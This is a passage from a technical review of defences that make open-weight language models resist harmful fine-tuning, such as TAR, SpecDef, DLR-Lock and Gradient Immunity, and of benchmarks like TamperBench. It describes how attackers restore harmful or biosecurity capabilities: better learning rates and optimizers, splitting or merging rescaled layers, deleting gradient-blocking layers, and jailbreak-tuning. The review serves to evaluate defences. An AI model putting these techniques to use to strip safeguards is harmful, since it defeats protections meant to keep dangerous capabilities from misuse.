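**resistance = tokens needed by the defended model ÷ tokens needed by the filtered model**

The filtered model is the baseline for absent knowledge, so a ratio of 1 means that a defence adds nothing beyond filtering. The table gives tokens in millions. The RMU models had filtering followed by unlearning.

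| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER's resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

Missing knowledge alone can't explain ratios this far above 1, because the filtered model also lacks most of the knowledge. Suppression raises the loss much more than filtering does. Before fine-tuning, the largest DETER model's loss on PubMed was about 8 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.2 higher for filtering alone. A difference of 8 means that the DETER model typically gave the correct next token about 1/3,000 of the probability that the unfiltered model did. Some of the added resistance could therefore be masking, as in early versions of TAR, where the loss rose sharply and then quickly recovered.

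Glarou and Jaggi found considerable evidence against this. For each model, they searched over learning rates and warmup lengths and reported the fastest attack, and the best rate was never at the edge of the range. The loss of the DETER models also fell gradually during fine-tuning. In a different version, ordinary training and suppression shared the optimizer's running averages. This made the model look far worse at medicine before fine-tuning, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within a few steps. At 224 million parameters, this version's resistance was 2.5, compared with 3.4 when the averages were separate, so a high starting loss is a poor measure of resistance. Glarou and Jaggi did not try every kind of modification, however, and the true ratios could be lower.

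The fine-tuning budgets are also small in absolute terms, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. Each step used about 41,000 tokens, so the largest filtered model needed two or three steps and the DETER model about 51, or 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. One step more or fewer for the filtered model would change the ratio considerably.

These numbers look very different from the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because predicting PubMed text is not the same as knowing medicine. When the 521-million-parameter filtered model reached the target, it answered medical questions no better than before fine-tuning. It had probably picked up the style and vocabulary of research papers without learning many of the facts. The DETER model was still worse at medical questions when it reached the same target. The ratio therefore mainly shows how much longer a DETER model takes to adapt to medical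 writing, not that teaching it medicine takes 20 times as long.

### Using the same optimizer as in pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi used Muon, a newer optimizer, both to pretrain their main models and to attack them. Attacks with AdamW, the more common choice, were slower on these models. A tester who used AdamW would therefore overestimate how much training an attacker needs.

Unlike Adam, Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update about equally strong in every direction, so the two optimizers produce weights with different structures. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained one model with each optimizer and fine-tuned both models with both, using the best learning rate for each combination. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the model pretrained with Muon, fine-tuning with Muon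 reduced perplexity to 71.6% of its starting value, compared with 73.9% for Adam. In the model pretrained with Adam, fine-tuning with Adam reduced it to 71.0%, compared with 71.9% for Muon.

These gaps are small, and even smaller with LoRA. But loss often falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in the final result can mean many more steps to reach a fixed target. Mismatched optimizers also worked best at lower learning rates, so a tester who changes only the optimizer may get a worse result than necessary.

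Part of this error cancels in a resistance ratio, because the wrong optimizer also slows the attack on the undefended model. The ratio is too high only if the wrong optimizer slows the attack on the defended model more. This is plausible for a defence like TAR, though neither paper tested it. Qu and colleagues found that an optimizer mismatch makes models more sensitive to large updates, and attacks on TAR seem to fail because of large early updates.

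Most open-weight models were pretrained with Adam, so the usual AdamW attacks suit them. Some recent ones, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, used Muon, and tests of safeguards on those models should include attacks with Muon. Testers also need an undefended baseline with the same pretraining, or they could mistake the effect of the pretraining optimizer for the effect of the defence. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW perform better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon.

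## The theory of slowed convergence and its limits, 2025 to 2026

How fast an optimizer reaches a solution depends on the shape of the loss surface, so several groups have tried to derive mathematically how much a defence can slow fine-tuning, instead of inferring it from failed attacks. A proof would be valuable because tests can only lower an estimate of resistance. However, the existing results mostly apply to an attacker who runs a standard optimizer on the weights as released, and a real attacker can rewrite the weights first.

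### One learning rate for two curvatures

In the earlier example with two weights, no single learning rate suited both the steep direction and the shallow one. A wider gap between the curvatures makes the delay longer. For example, the loss ½(x² + 1,000y²) has a curvature of 1 along x and 1,000 along y. Gradient descent diverges if the learning rate η is above 0.002. At η = 0.001, y reaches zero in one step, but x shrinks by only 0.1% per step and takes about 4,600 steps to fall a hundredfold. Even at the best constant rate, just under 0.002, this takes about 2,300 steps.

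An attacker who tries every constant learning rate will find this model slow to train. But if the attacker replaces y with a new weight v, equal to y times the square root of 1,000, the loss becomes ½(x² + v²). This loss has a curvature of 1 in both directions, so gradient descent with η = 1 reaches the minimum in one step. The replacement changes the numbers that describe the model but not what the model can compute. A model can therefore be slow to train at every constant learning rate, and that resistance can still depend on the choice of coordinates.

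In the original coordinates, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature, is diagonal with entries 1 and 1,000. Its condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, here the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest, or 1,000. The change of coordinates lowers κ to 1.

Adam does some of this rescaling automatically, but not when the steep direction runs diagonally between the axes of different weights. If that direction lies halfway between the axes of two weights, each weight has a curvature of about 500 by itself, so giving each its own step size doesn't help.

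Multiplying the whole loss by a small constant is a much weaker defence. It leaves κ unchanged, and an attacker using plain gradient descent can cancel the slowdown by raising the learning rate. It barely affects Adam, which divides the constant out, unless the gradients become small enough for the ε term in Adam's divisor to matter.

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, tested a related case. They trained two matrices to have a given product, after making one matrix 100 times larger and the other 100 times smaller. This leaves the product unchanged but raises their lower bound on κ 100-million-fold, because the bound grows with the fourth power of the scaling factor. Stochastic gradient descent diverged at two of the three learning rates and stalled at the third. Adam converged at all three, but more slowly than with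 balanced matrices.

### The condition number as a measure of immunization

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used κ to define an immunized model, meaning one that is hard to fine-tune on a harmful task but not on others. Their attacker keeps a linear feature extractor θ fixed and uses gradient descent to train a linear classifier on its output. If X is the matrix of harmful data, the Hessian of the attacker's squared loss is, up to a constant,

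**H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX**

The defender chooses θ and so partly determines the curvature the attacker will face. The model counts as immunized if κ is much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw data, κ is no larger for the desired task, and performance on the desired task stays about the same.

Suppose K has 100 and 1 on its diagonal for the harmful data, and 1 and 100 for the desired data. An extractor that multiplies the first feature by 10 changes the harmful values to 10,000 and 1, and the desired values to 100 and 100. The harmful task's κ rises from 100 to 10,000, while the desired task's κ falls from 100 to 1. But if both datasets had the same K, every extractor would give both tasks the same κ, and the defender could not slow one without slowing the other. Zheng and colleagues find that how much a model can be immunized depends on the angles between the main directions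 in which the two datasets vary. This could be a problem for language models, because text about dangerous biology presumably has much in common with text about harmless biology.

To find a suitable extractor, they add two penalties to ordinary training, one that raises κ for the harmful task and one that lowers it for the desired task. They also report success with deep image networks, which their theory doesn't cover.

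The link between κ and speed comes from a standard result for gradient descent on a loss that curves upwards in every direction:

**squared distance after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × squared distance at the start**

This is an upper limit on the remaining distance, so a large κ allows slow progress but does not guarantee it. For the example with curvatures of 1 and 1,000, the limit allows about 9,200 steps for a hundredfold reduction, twice as many as the run needs. A run that started at x = 0 would finish in one step. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes the same objection and calls a large κ necessary but not sufficient for slow convergence.

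In the linear case, an attacker who has θ can also cancel it easily if it is invertible, by multiplying the features by its inverse. Or the attacker can skip gradient descent, since an exact formula gives the best classifier for a squared loss. The resistance that Zheng and colleagues define therefore holds almost only against attackers who use gradient descent in the defender's coordinates.

### Slowing a language model without changing its outputs

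In a February 2026 paper on the limits of such defences, Rosati and colleagues extended the approach to large language models. They start from classical formulas for the number of steps that gradient methods need. For Nesterov's method, which has the best possible guarantee among methods that use only gradients, the formula for a convex loss is

**steps = √(2LD²/ε) − 1**

where L is the largest curvature anywhere, D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. A defender could try to increase D, but pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. Trapping the optimizer in a bad local minimum is not promising either, because such minima seem to be rare and an attacker can add noise to escape them. That leaves L.

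This formula gives a sufficient number of steps, but training may need fewer, so a large L doesn't guarantee slow training. If the defender made every direction equally steep, the attacker could lower the learning rate and follow the same path. The defence therefore needs very steep directions alongside ordinary ones.

A network multiplies its layers together, so the weights in one layer affect the curvature for others. If a network has three weights and its output is w₃w₂w₁x, the second derivative of the output with respect to w₁ and w₃ is w₂x. Making w₂ a thousand times larger therefore makes this derivative a thousand times larger. Rosati and colleagues prove a version for matrices:

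**largest singular value of the Hessian ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(W) × σ(C) × cos φ₁ × cos φ₂**

W is a weight matrix, and its largest singular value σ₁(W) is the most it can stretch any vector. A and C are the other factors in the same part of the Hessian, and they depend on the data and the remaining layers. The cosines measure how closely the directions of these matrices line up. A defender can raise the bound without limit by increasing σ₁(W), unless either cosine is zero, which makes the bound useless.

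Enlarging W alone would change the model's outputs, so when SpecDef (short for spectral deformation) multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α, it also inserts a new layer next to each matrix to divide them by α again. In the three-weight network, w₂ becomes αw₂, and a new weight c = 1/α cancels the change. If α is 10,000, c is 0.0001, and adding 0.001 to c makes the output eleven times as large.

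This also suggests why Adam can overcome a scaled-down loss but not SpecDef. An Adam step of normal size in c ruins the output, so the attacker has to lower the learning rate until changes in c are safe, and at that rate the other weights hardly move. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models learn nothing below a certain rate, and they suggest starting with α near the reciprocal of that rate.

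Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it changed benchmark scores by no more than one point even when α was a billion. With α at 10,000, every relearning run diverged almost immediately at all five learning rates tested, with divergence defined as a doubling of the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Three optimizers that take more account of curvature or of the weights' matrix structure (Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon) also failed once α was large enough. Newton's method solved the one-weight example in a single step, but it is exact only when the curvature is constant, and SpecDef can also make the curvature change rapidly as the weights move.

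Setting α too low can help the attacker. In a test of harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, the unmodified model took 293 steps to pass the target score of 60%. With α at 1,000, the average score reached 67% in about 33 steps, though at least one of the three runs diverged. With α at 1 million, all the runs diverged and the average score was 4%. SpecDef also blocks training on every subject, so developers who want people to adapt their models can't use it in this form.

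### How an attacker can restore the speed

No nonlinear function separates the enlarged matrix from the layer that cancels it, so an attacker can multiply the two and recover the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not try to disguise the extra layers because they prove that a more general attack works against any defence of this kind.

The general attack turns the defender's method around. A weight of 1,000,000 is the same as 1,000 × 1,000, or 100 × 100 × 100. Similarly, an attacker can split a matrix with an enormous singular value into several layers with moderate ones, without changing the output. If M is the largest singular value in any of n weight matrices, inserting at most (k − 1)n linear layers is enough to satisfy

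**largest singular value ≤ M^(1/k)**

The model's size therefore grows in proportion to k, while its largest singular value falls from M to the kth root of M. This favours the attacker, because the defender has to square M to make the attacker double k. If singular values of 100 cause no trouble, for example, the attacker needs k = 3 when M is a million and k = 6 when M is a trillion.

A second theorem extends the attack to any defence that relies on unlimited curvature. It assumes a feed-forward network, inputs of limited size, and activation functions that don't greatly amplify their inputs and have similarly limited derivatives. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so the defence must enlarge some weights, which an attacker can then split. Rosati and colleagues argue that standard language models come close enough to meeting the assumptions,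 though a very unusual architecture might not.

The first theorem guarantees smaller singular values, but not that training returns to its old speed, because moderate values in many layers still multiply. The evidence that training can regain its speed comes from experiments. When SpecDef had changed one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, adding one layer restored training at α = 100,000, adding two restored it at 1 million, and adding three restored it at 1 billion. Relearning then took 30 to 130 steps, compared with 80 when α was 1.

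Undoing SpecDef this way took more memory and time when SpecDef had changed every layer. On a model with 360 million parameters, SpecDef had already more than doubled the size. The attacker then had to multiply the size by about 4 at α = 100,000 and by about 10 at α = 10 million. In one case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A similar increase on a very large model could prevent someone with a single graphics processor from running the attack. But against SpecDef itself, the attacker can merge the paired layers instead, which takes almost no computation.

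SpecDef's resistance ratio is therefore very large for someone who fine-tunes the file as it is, but close to 1 for someone who inspects it first. Rosati and colleagues accept this, and recommend such methods against accidental loss of safeguards but not against determined attackers. Their theorems don't cover defences that don't need unlimited curvature, such as flattening the harmful loss or keeping the harmful knowledge out of the model.

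Sakamoto and colleagues tested whether a defender could hide bad coordinates by training them into a network instead of constructing them by hand. They trained a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits to keep its outputs while increasing its curvature. Gradient descent never found the highly curved versions, although simple rescaling shows that they exist. The researchers call the approach self-defeating because the defender must use optimization to find weights that resist optimization. Their test used a small network and two rough measures of difficulty, so it doesn't show what longer training of a large model could achieve.

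### Earlier defences at five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct defended with TAR and RepNoise in the same learning-rate tests as GradDiff-WMDP. They counted the steps until a model passed 60% on the biosecurity questions, stopped after 510 steps, and averaged over three seeds. The table shows four of the five learning rates, as multiples of the lowest, with final scores in brackets. ELM and RMU are unlearning methods that don't simulate fine-tuning attacks.

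| Model | Score before attack | Lowest rate | 5 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 20 (62.9%) | 10 (60.9%) |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 33 (63.5%) | 23 (62.1%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (62.7%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |

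At the lowest learning rate, TAR looks almost impossible to fine-tune, since its score rises by less than two points in 510 steps. At a learning rate five times higher, its score reaches about 61% in 126 steps.

Some resistance remains even at the better rates. The fastest attack on TAR took 66 steps, compared with 20 for ELM, a resistance ratio of about 3. The attacks in TAR's own paper had implied a ratio above 25. The new figure is approximate, because the step counts are coarse and a wider search might find faster attacks on either model. It is still a better estimate, because it compares the best result for each model over several rates.

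A *Deep Ignorance* model trained on strictly filtered data also did worse than expected. It reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at ten times the lowest rate, but passed 60% in 126 steps at thirty times the lowest rate. O'Brien and colleagues had reported resistance to about 10,000 steps. The results don't necessarily conflict, because they also found that multiple-choice scores can rise even when a filtered model trains on false biology.

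With larger batches, which average each gradient over more examples, the filtered model passed 60% in about 200 steps at the lower rate. Rosati and colleagues suggest from this result that filtering may obfuscate gradients. But larger batches also give the model more text at each step, which could explain the improvement by itself.

### Why the earlier defences slow training

None of these earlier defences works by enlarging weights. Rosati and colleagues found that the singular values in the defended models closely matched those in the original model, and none exceeded about 15. Their theorems therefore don't explain why TAR and RepNoise fail.

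They suspect that these defences make the harmful loss unusually flat in the directions the attacker needs, while other directions stay steep enough to limit the learning rate. To test this, they used SpecDef as an attack, with α small enough to sharpen the loss without making training diverge. At a learning rate where RepNoise had reached 46% after 510 steps, it now passed 60% in 26 steps. TAR had reached 30% after 510 steps and now averaged 51% after about 70, although at least one run diverged.

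The same change also cut the number of steps needed to train the undefended model from 100 to 20. Sharpening the loss therefore acted partly like raising the learning rate, which defeats these defences on its own. The experiment is consistent with the flatness explanation but doesn't establish it. For TAR, the explanation also has to fit the exploding gradients that Qi and colleagues observed early in training.

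Results on TAR varied with the optimizer. Sophia brought the score to 62% in 86 steps at its lowest learning rate, while every AdaHessian run diverged and Muon left the score near 30% after hundreds of steps. A tester who tried only one of these optimizers could have judged TAR either weak or resistant.

### Adding plateaus

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, from November 2026, tries to create flatness deliberately. Its theory gives a lower bound on the harmful loss that remains after a number of steps, and this bound is high when κ is large and the gradients stay small throughout the attack. This improves on the upper bound that Zheng and colleagues used, because a lower bound can guarantee slow progress. But the theory assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset and a loss that curves upwards in every direction, and these conditions don't hold when people fine-tune language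 models.

The resulting defence, BECON, penalizes the model during training if one small step along the harmful gradient would greatly reduce the harmful loss. It also tries to increase an estimate of κ. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* tested the two parts separately and together in a setting where a company fine-tunes models on customers' data and a fifth of the examples are harmful. Ordinary safety training left 23.9% of answers harmful. Increasing κ alone reduced this to 20.1%, the penalty alone reduced it to 10.4%, and using both reduced it to 3.7%.

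The open-weight tests were harder because the attacker trained only on harmful examples and chose the training settings. After five passes over the data at a low learning rate, BECON gave harmful answers 1% of the time, compared with 13% for RepNoise and 43% for TAR. BECON's figure rose to 50% after fifty passes, and to 48% after five passes at ten times the learning rate.

Much of the apparent delay therefore came from a low learning rate. These attacks used AdamW, so small gradients would not have made the steps much smaller. A plateau probably delays AdamW mainly because it is wide, and larger steps cross it sooner. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. Its open-weight results don't include an undefended model, so a resistance ratio can't be calculated from them.

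### Making each training step more expensive

DLR-Lock, which Sakamoto and colleagues proposed in May 2026, relies mainly on making training take more memory or computation, rather than on the loss surface. It replaces each feed-forward block in a language model with a chain of about 140 thin layers that has about the same number of parameters and is trained to produce the same output. A computer running the model can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but training requires storing those outputs or computing them again. Changing the optimizer or rescaling the weights doesn't remove this requirement.

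Sakamoto and colleagues measure success by dividing the fewest processor-hours needed to attack the locked model by the fewest needed to attack the original. This is essentially the resistance ratio, but it also counts the time used to search for good settings. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the locked version needed 4.8 times as many training tokens to reach its best loss as the original needed to match it. Recomputing the outputs added a third to the computation per token, which brought the total ratio to 6.4. The locked version's running time was 109 times as long, but this includes slow code that an attacker could improve, so they treat it as an upper limit.

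They call 6.4 a floor, which is too strong because the factor of 4.8 comes from attacks at four learning rates, and a better attack might reduce it. The extra third does follow from the design if the attacker saves memory by recomputing. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model they report a ratio of 13.3, but the best learning rate for the locked model was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

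The ratio was smaller for models they trained from scratch, between 3.1 and 4.2 on ordinary text. When they fine-tuned these models on harmful questions and answers, the locked models needed 3.2 times as many tokens as the originals at 0.6 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 8 billion. On a simple sentiment classification task, the locked and original models needed about the same number of steps, so the locked models were slower only because each step took longer.

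Attackers can also train ordinary blocks to imitate the chains and then fine-tune the recovered model. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much compute as locking the model did. For the smallest model, that was about 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or a few hours on one modern graphics processor running efficiently, though thin layers would make it slower. One person could do this and share the unlocked weights with everyone.

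DLR-Lock makes fine-tuning more expensive on every subject, so it affects honest users too. It can also reduce a model's quality. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, fell from 73.0% to 58.1% on MMLU after locking. Sakamoto and colleagues expect a smaller loss if developers spend longer locking their own models and use the original training data.

### Switching off harmful gradients

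Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, proposed in August 2026 to block the gradients from harmful examples completely. They add a fixed layer after a model's last transformer layer. If h is the list of activations for one token, written as a row, the new layer outputs

**(hWhᵀ)h**

The first added layer multiplies the activations h by a single number. The matrix W acts only on directions absent from the activations on a chosen set of harmful examples, so hW is zero for those examples. Every term in the layer's gradient contains hW or the equivalent product with W transposed, so the gradient is also zero and earlier layers can't learn from those examples. A second added layer reverses the multiplication, so the model's answers stay the same. In practice hW is only close to zero, so the defence sets the gradient to zero whenever the size of hW relative to h is below a threshold.

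In Huang and colleagues' tests, the protected models were no more harmful after fine-tuning than before. On one set of harmful requests, fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 1% for a protected 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but raised it from 1% to 74% for the unprotected model. But for two of the three datasets, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that Huang and colleagues had used to build the defence, and they had set the threshold to block all of those examples. The attacker trained only layers before the block, and those layers received no gradient, so the model had almost no way to change.

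*Gradient Immunity* makes gradients vanish on purpose. The shortcut that defeated PixelDefend, treating the defence as if it did nothing, fits even better here because the two layers in *Gradient Immunity* together leave the activations almost unchanged. An attacker who deleted both layers would lose practically nothing.

Huang and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model. They assume the provider has protected the added layers, for example by encrypting them or merging them with nearby computations, while leaving most other weights open. This setting differs from an ordinary open-weight release, and their main experiments don't test whether such protection would work.

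The block also has limits when it stays in place. On the hardest of the three datasets, it stopped the gradients from 21% of safe examples in one model and 31% in the other. Harmful examples that the threshold misses can gradually change the activations until the block no longer detects other harmful examples. As the defender adds more harmful examples, their activations may also cover every direction, leaving none from which to build W.

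## Systematic searches over attack settings and longer training, 2026

Rosati and colleagues cut TAR's estimated resistance ratio from above 25 to about 3 by comparing the best of several learning rates, but they tested only a few defences on one model. Two other studies from 2026 were much broader. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best attack settings separately for each model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) fixed most settings and ran the attack for longer.

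### Searching for the best attack on each model

Developers often report that their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, but a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that outside testers could confirm resistance to only several hundred. Casper and colleagues also know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported attacking it with fine-tuning before release.

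TamperBench is a toolkit that attacks any open-weight model and scores the result in a standard way. Its main experiments concern refusals, not unlearning. They measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Answers score highly if they comply with the request and are specific and convincing.

For each pair of model and attack, the toolkit runs 40 trials. Each trial fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model with a different combination of settings, such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the prompt format. The search uses the scores so far to choose the next combination, so later trials concentrate on settings that look promising. The search covers learning rates that span a factor of 1,000, which makes it much less likely that a model looks resistant only because the tester picked a bad learning rate.

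Hossain and colleagues then discard any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its previous score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices per question. They take the most harmful remaining trial as the result for the pair. Without this rule, the search can select a model that complies with every request but answers few knowledge questions correctly. When they selected for harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

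### Every released model had a successful attack

Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Six of the attacks fine-tuned on harmful examples, two fine-tuned on harmless text, and one altered the model's internal representations without changing its weights. Worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for every model. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

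The most effective attack on 14 of the models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak prompt to the harmful training examples. It averaged 0.84, but ordinary full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker would lose little by using a standard method. Smaller searches scored 0.88 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so these models' larger size didn't protect them.

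A model can score low without resisting the attack. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were less specific and convincing.

Among the defended models, only TAR clearly lowered the worst case, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. Some of this reduction came from refusals that persisted. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

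However, the released TAR model performed much worse than the undefended model before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro compared with about 0.45. Part of the gap arose because the TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter. When Hossain and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers more flexibly, TAR's score rose only to 0.24, still a loss of about 60% of the undefended model's margin over guessing.

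This loss also makes the attack results harder to interpret. The 10% rule compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack, so an attacked TAR model could pass with a score of about 0.16. The attacker would then have a compliant but not very capable model. The search did not look for settings that would also repair the model's abilities.

TAR's apparent benefit also depends heavily on the judge. In the results above, GPT-4o-mini applied a written rubric. When the judge was a smaller model trained to imitate such ratings, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model, which makes TAR look far more resistant.

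The search also used only AdamW and did not vary warmup, although a longer warmup was part of the change that made Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR reliable. Hossain and colleagues tried two other optimizers and found no stronger attack, but they tested them only on an undefended model. A wider search could therefore reduce TAR's advantage further.

### Defences that worked only against a weaker attack

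Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models: Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-8B. On the instruction-tuned Llama model and Qwen3-8B, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on the instruction-tuned Llama model and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine pushed the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below random guessing, yet harmfulness still averaged at least 0.70.

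These results apply to particular versions of the defences, mostly with the original papers' default settings. Some of those versions may not have worked well in the first place. RSN-Tune showed no benefit even when Hossain and colleagues ran its developers' own code. CTRL rewrites training data to make it safer, but training on the same data without the rewriting damaged the model just as badly.

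Several of the defences had been designed for milder attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a milder attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned Booster and a simplified TAR against it. The simplified TAR simulates an attack of one step instead of 64. Tuning sometimes helped a lot. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-tuned Llama model.

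The mild attack's settings were searched again after the defences were tuned, so these gains are not just the result of one badly chosen learning rate. The gains could be useful to a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and controls the length of each run, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train for as long as they like. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

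### Four ways of anticipating an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues explain such failures by what the defences optimise. They reviewed fifteen defences, including self-destructing ones, which try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. All fifteen start from ordinary safety training and add to it, and Zloczower and colleagues sort these additions into four loss templates.

| Template | What the defence adds | What it assumes about the attack | Examples |
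|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Safe behaviour under small changes to weights or activations | The changes stay small | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | Disruption of the representations of harmful text | The attacker depends on those representations | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | A penalty on the result of a simulated attack | The real attack resembles the simulated one | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
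| Coupling | A link between learning harmful answers and losing other abilities | The link survives further training | SEAM, SDD |

The robust-region template, for example, minimises

**the largest value of L(θ + δ) for any allowed change δ**

where L is the safety-training loss and θ the released weights. This says nothing about what happens once fine-tuning has moved the weights further than the allowed δ. Image attackers have to respect a similar limit, but someone fine-tuning a downloaded model does not.

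Booster, a look-ahead defence, comes close to masking gradients by design. It simulates one step of fixed length α along the harmful gradient and penalises the drop in harmful loss. For a small step, that drop is roughly α times the size of the gradient, so Booster mainly flattens the harmful loss at the released weights. The loss may still fall steeply a short distance away, which the Adam optimiser can easily cover.

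This analysis gives a reason to expect failure under longer training but doesn't prove it. Training against short simulated attacks can produce resistance to longer ones. TAR's developers, for example, found that their model withstood runs several times longer than those simulated in training.

### Training for three epochs

To test the prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They did not test TAR or any information-removal defence. They fine-tuned the defended and undefended models on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run.

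Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale (range 0.022 to 0.520). Because that count includes even very small increases, a comparison with the undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three epochs and the undefended model scored 0.528, so the defences had made practically no difference in that setting.

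Most of the runs also did not need three epochs, since harmfulness usually rose within the first, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Many of these defences may therefore have caused little delay, though the early measurements are too rough to show exactly how much.

VAA on Zephyr was the clearest exception: its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But this model was already much less capable at release, scoring 0.425 on a set of multiple-choice questions where undefended Zephyr scored 0.664. Zloczower and colleagues don't know whether it would remain resistant in a still longer run.

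In other runs, the attack made the model more compliant but less capable. For VAA on Qwen3 at the highest rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly what guessing would give. For CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness ended at 0.521 and capability fell less, from 0.574 to 0.501. For Vaccine on Llama-2, by contrast, capability improved while harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

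Each combination of model, defence and learning rate had only one run, so some individual results could be due to chance. This matters most for the exceptions, because resistance to fine-tuning has varied with the random seed in earlier tests.

### Why delay is different from masking

A defence that fails only after longer training still forces the attacker to use more compute, provided that a thorough search of the attack settings doesn't find a much shorter attack. If the search finds an attack almost as short as the best one on the undefended model, the apparent delay came from gradient masking.

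Running the original attack for longer can't distinguish these cases, because it succeeds in both. Searching over attack settings can distinguish them only if the tester also records how much training the best attack needed. TamperBench reports the most harmful result from runs of up to 1,024 steps. A defence that raised the minimum training needed for a successful attack from 20 steps to 800 would look like a complete failure on that measure.

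Zloczower and colleagues recorded harmfulness throughout each run but tried only three learning rates. They also used a schedule designed for the full three epochs, with a long warmup, so an attacker planning a short run could probably succeed sooner than their early measurements suggest. Neither study therefore provides a resistance ratio, which would require a separate search at each training budget for both the defended and the undefended model.

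In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) scored models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack to try to reward those that resist for longer. They multiplied safety, measured as the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model got wrong, by its accuracy on general questions, and added up the products over the run. A model that stays safe for 400 steps therefore scores better than one that fails after 50, provided both remain capable.

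TAR ranked last of the eleven models, with a total score of 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its safety score was 0.917 and its capability score was 0.144. Guessing on WMDP would give a safety score of 0.75, so the TAR model did worse than guessing and probably often failed to give a valid answer. The main comparison used one learning rate, and the collapse in capability may be the same kind that Qi and colleagues avoided by starting training more gently.

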